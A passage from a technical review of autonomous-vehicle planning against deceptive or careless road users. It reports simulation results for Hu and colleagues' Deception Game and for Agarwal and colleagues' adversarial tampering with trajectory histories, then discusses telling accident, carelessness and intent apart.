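In a simplified version that Hu and colleagues could solve almost exactly, the Deception Game car had no failures in 1,000 trials when the inference hypothesis held, and took 4.73 seconds on average. A car that always guarded against both types also had no failures, but took 6.27 seconds. A car that assumed the person was the likelier type took 4.49 seconds and failed in 11% of trials. When the hypothesis was broken by letting the person act like a type that the car assigned only a 5% probability, the Deception Game car failed in 3.3% of trials, while the car that guarded against both types still had no failures.

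The full version added nine possible destinations and was too large to solve exactly, so Hu and colleagues approximated the solution with adversarial reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of 1,000 trials in which the car crashed or left the road. The figures in brackets also include trials where the car ran out of time.

| Person's behaviour | Car trusts the likeliest type | Contingency planner | Car guards against every type | Deception Game |
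|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for a goal, with some randomness | 10.3% (10.3%) | 6.0% (14.5%) | 5.2% (54.5%) | 0.5% (0.7%) |
| Hostile, ignores the car's beliefs | 5.2% (5.2%) | 1.5% (2.3%) | 7.4% (81.2%) | 1.0% (1.5%) |
| Deceptive, within the hypothesis | 40.7% (40.7%) | 31.2% (39.5%) | 22.3% (84.6%) | 5.7% (5.9%) |
| Deceptive, breaks the hypothesis | 62.5% (62.5%) | 51.3% (53.6%) | 8.1% (84.4%) | 36.4% (36.4%) |

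The contingency planner in this comparison permanently drops unlikely types, so it can't recover if one of them becomes likely again. It did fairly well with ordinary pedestrians but badly with deceptive ones.

The Deception Game car did best in the top row, where nobody was hostile, so in this simulation protection against deception didn't make the car worse in the typical case. The bottom row is more worrying, because once the person could break the inference hypothesis, the car failed in more than a third of trials, over four times as often as the car that guarded against everything. However, that cautious car reached its target in time in only about 16% of trials. It also failed in 22.3% of trials against the deceptive person who kept to the hypothesis, although guarding against every type should be the safest policy. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that approximate solutions of this kind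 have no theoretical guarantee.

Hu and colleagues also tried the method with a large neural forecaster at one intersection taken from recorded traffic. The hostile driver learned to make small movements that sharply changed the car's forecast. A planner that replanned with the newest forecast at every step collided, while the Deception Game car drove more slowly early on and got through. They treat this as a demonstration, and they set the scene's target and failure conditions by hand.

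### Tampering with the record of past movements

The adversary in Agarwal and colleagues' game also misleads the forecaster, but it does so by altering the record of past movements rather than by moving on the road. Its only restraint is a penalty proportional to the squared size of the changes. Shifting 20 recorded positions by 10 centimetres each is penalised one-twentieth as much as shifting one by 2 metres, so the adversary tends to make many small changes. These look more like sensor errors or slightly different behaviour than a planned deception.

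Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on lane changes that volunteers drove in a simulator, where two cars had to swap lanes within 135 metres. They trained the forecaster on speeds of up to 35 metres per second and tested it on faster drives. The adversary could alter only the other car's history. On the fast drives, the overall score was 30% better than for a forecaster trained with random noise, so targeted distortions helped more than random ones. On ordinary drives, the method did about as well as normal training but slightly worse than training with noise or with extra data. The test measured how well the forecaster handled unfamiliar speeds, and no driver was trying to mislead anyone.

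Training took about 2,000 iterations on the lane changes and 500 on a simpler artificial problem. Agarwal and colleagues describe convergence as slow in practice and sensitive to the penalty weights, even though both networks had only two layers.

### Accident, carelessness or intent?

A cyclist may veer because he hits a pothole, is looking at his phone, or wants to frighten the driver. The veer can look the same in all three cases, but each requires a different forecast.

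When a cyclist veers around a pothole, the probability of the veer doesn't depend on what the car does. A nominal planner or an ordinary conformal margin correctly assumes this, and past recordings are a fair guide if there are enough of them. A careless cyclist isn't aiming at the car either, but he won't make room for it, so a planner that assumes cooperation will underestimate the danger. Carelessness often lasts several seconds, which suits Fisac and colleagues' method, and a contingency planner can use it as a warning sign. RSS, Mobileye's set of formal driving rules, is designed for such mistakes as long as they are reasonable.

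If the cyclist intends harm, they are more likely to veer when it would do more harm, and they may hide the signs. Of the methods in this section, only Hu and colleagues' analysis allows for someone who plans around the car's beliefs, but only within the inference hypothesis. Reachability analysis also covers intentional harm, because it covers every physically possible action.

Adversarial forecasters also calculate as if other people meant harm. Kedia et al. and Zhao and Soatto do this to find dangerous behaviour, but nobody in their tests is trying to hit the car. Steering a forecast towards the car's plan can therefore make the car more cautious about a careless pedestrian than it needs to be.

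Crash records and recordings of ordinary traffic can help estimate how often people are careless. They are a poorer guide to intent, because people can change their behaviour once they learn how automated cars respond. If pedestrians discover that a cautious car always stops for them, they may step out in front of it more often.
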